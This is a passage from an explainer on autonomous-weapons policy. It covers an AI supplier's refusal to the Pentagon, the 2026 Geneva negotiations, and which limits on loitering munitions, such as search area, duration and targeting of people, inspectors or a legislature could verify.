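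The Pentagon's strongest argument is that publicly accountable officials should decide. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can do much about a company's terms of service. Commanders also need to know that a supplier will not withdraw a tool during a war. On the company's side, the engineers who build a model may know better than anyone how it fails, and a manufacturer acts responsibly when it refuses to certify a product for a use in which it would fail. The company's refusal is therefore easier to defend when it rests on reliability, which tests can settle, than when it rests on which wars or weapons are moral.

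Either way, a supplier's refusal is a weak limit on target-selection rules. The customer can turn to a competitor, as the Pentagon did. A refusal would also not affect most current weapons with broad rules, since a loitering munition that looks for radars does not need a large language model. And a ban on fully autonomous weapons does not cover a model that proposes a thousand targets a day for people to approve. OpenAI's clause is also weak because the policy behind it does not require a human in the loop. Congress is a better place to set limits, since they would apply to every supplier.

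### Which limits could an outsider verify?

Inspectors can count warships and watch a state destroy its stockpile of mines, but they cannot check a munition's settings in the same way, because changing the settings does not change how the munition looks. The same coastal munition could be set to search 96 square kilometres one day and 960 the next.

The Geneva talks made this problem worse in September. An earlier draft had a paragraph against states manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from September 3, the chair explained why he had removed it. Some delegations thought "shall" sounded like treaty language, and "should" might have weakened existing duties. Without the paragraph, the limits mostly concern how people use a weapon, which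 is harder to observe than what they own.

States are also unlikely to let outsiders inspect their weapons' software. Türkiye declared that nothing in the report should require it to share source code or training data. Even an inspector with the code would learn only which rules the weapon can accept, because staff load the target-selection rule before each mission.

A weapon's hardware sets an outer limit on the area it can search. Suppose the coastal munition flies at 180 kilometres an hour and its sensor covers a strip 1 kilometre wide. With two hours of fuel, it can scan up to 360 square kilometres. Limiting it to 96 square kilometres by fuel alone would leave about 32 minutes of search time, which few armed forces would accept. States will sometimes agree to physical limits, however. Under the CCW's 1996 mine rules, for example, at least nine in ten anti-personnel mines scattered from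 a distance must destroy themselves within 30 days, and anyone with a sample of the mines can test that.

| Limit | What an outsider could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No targeting of people | Whether the sensor can detect a person at all | Whether a weapon with a camera carries a profile of people |
| Only certain kinds of object | What the weapon hit, if investigators can reach the site | The profile that staff loaded |
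| Area | The weapon's range, and whether strikes fell outside a declared zone | The boundary that staff entered |
| Duration | Fuel or battery capacity | Any shorter time window |
| Number of attacks | Warheads per weapon, and strikes that witnesses report | The total that the commander authorised |
| Human supervision | Whether the weapon has a link or a self-destruct device | Whether anyone was watching |

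A ban on targeting people would be easiest to verify for weapons with simple sensors. A munition that detects only radar emissions cannot target soldiers on foot. A drone with a camera is far harder to judge, because a software update could add people to its target library. If such a drone killed someone, investigators might never establish whether a pilot or the software had selected that person.

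The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that states keep sealed records of each attack and give an international body only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the record. The hash would reveal nothing useful to an enemy. If the state later handed over the record, investigators could recompute the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the record. Applied to a target-selection rule, this would stop officials from narrowing the written rule after a munition had hit a clinic. It would not prove that the munition had followed the rule, and the state could refuse to hand over the record.

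A legislature is in a better position, because it can demand secret records from its own armed forces. If Congress enacted the Senate's record-keeping requirement, auditors with security clearances could take a random sample of missions, including those nobody had complained about, and compare the area the commander authorised with the coordinates staff loaded and the places the munitions struck. Foreign governments would have to trust the auditors' findings.
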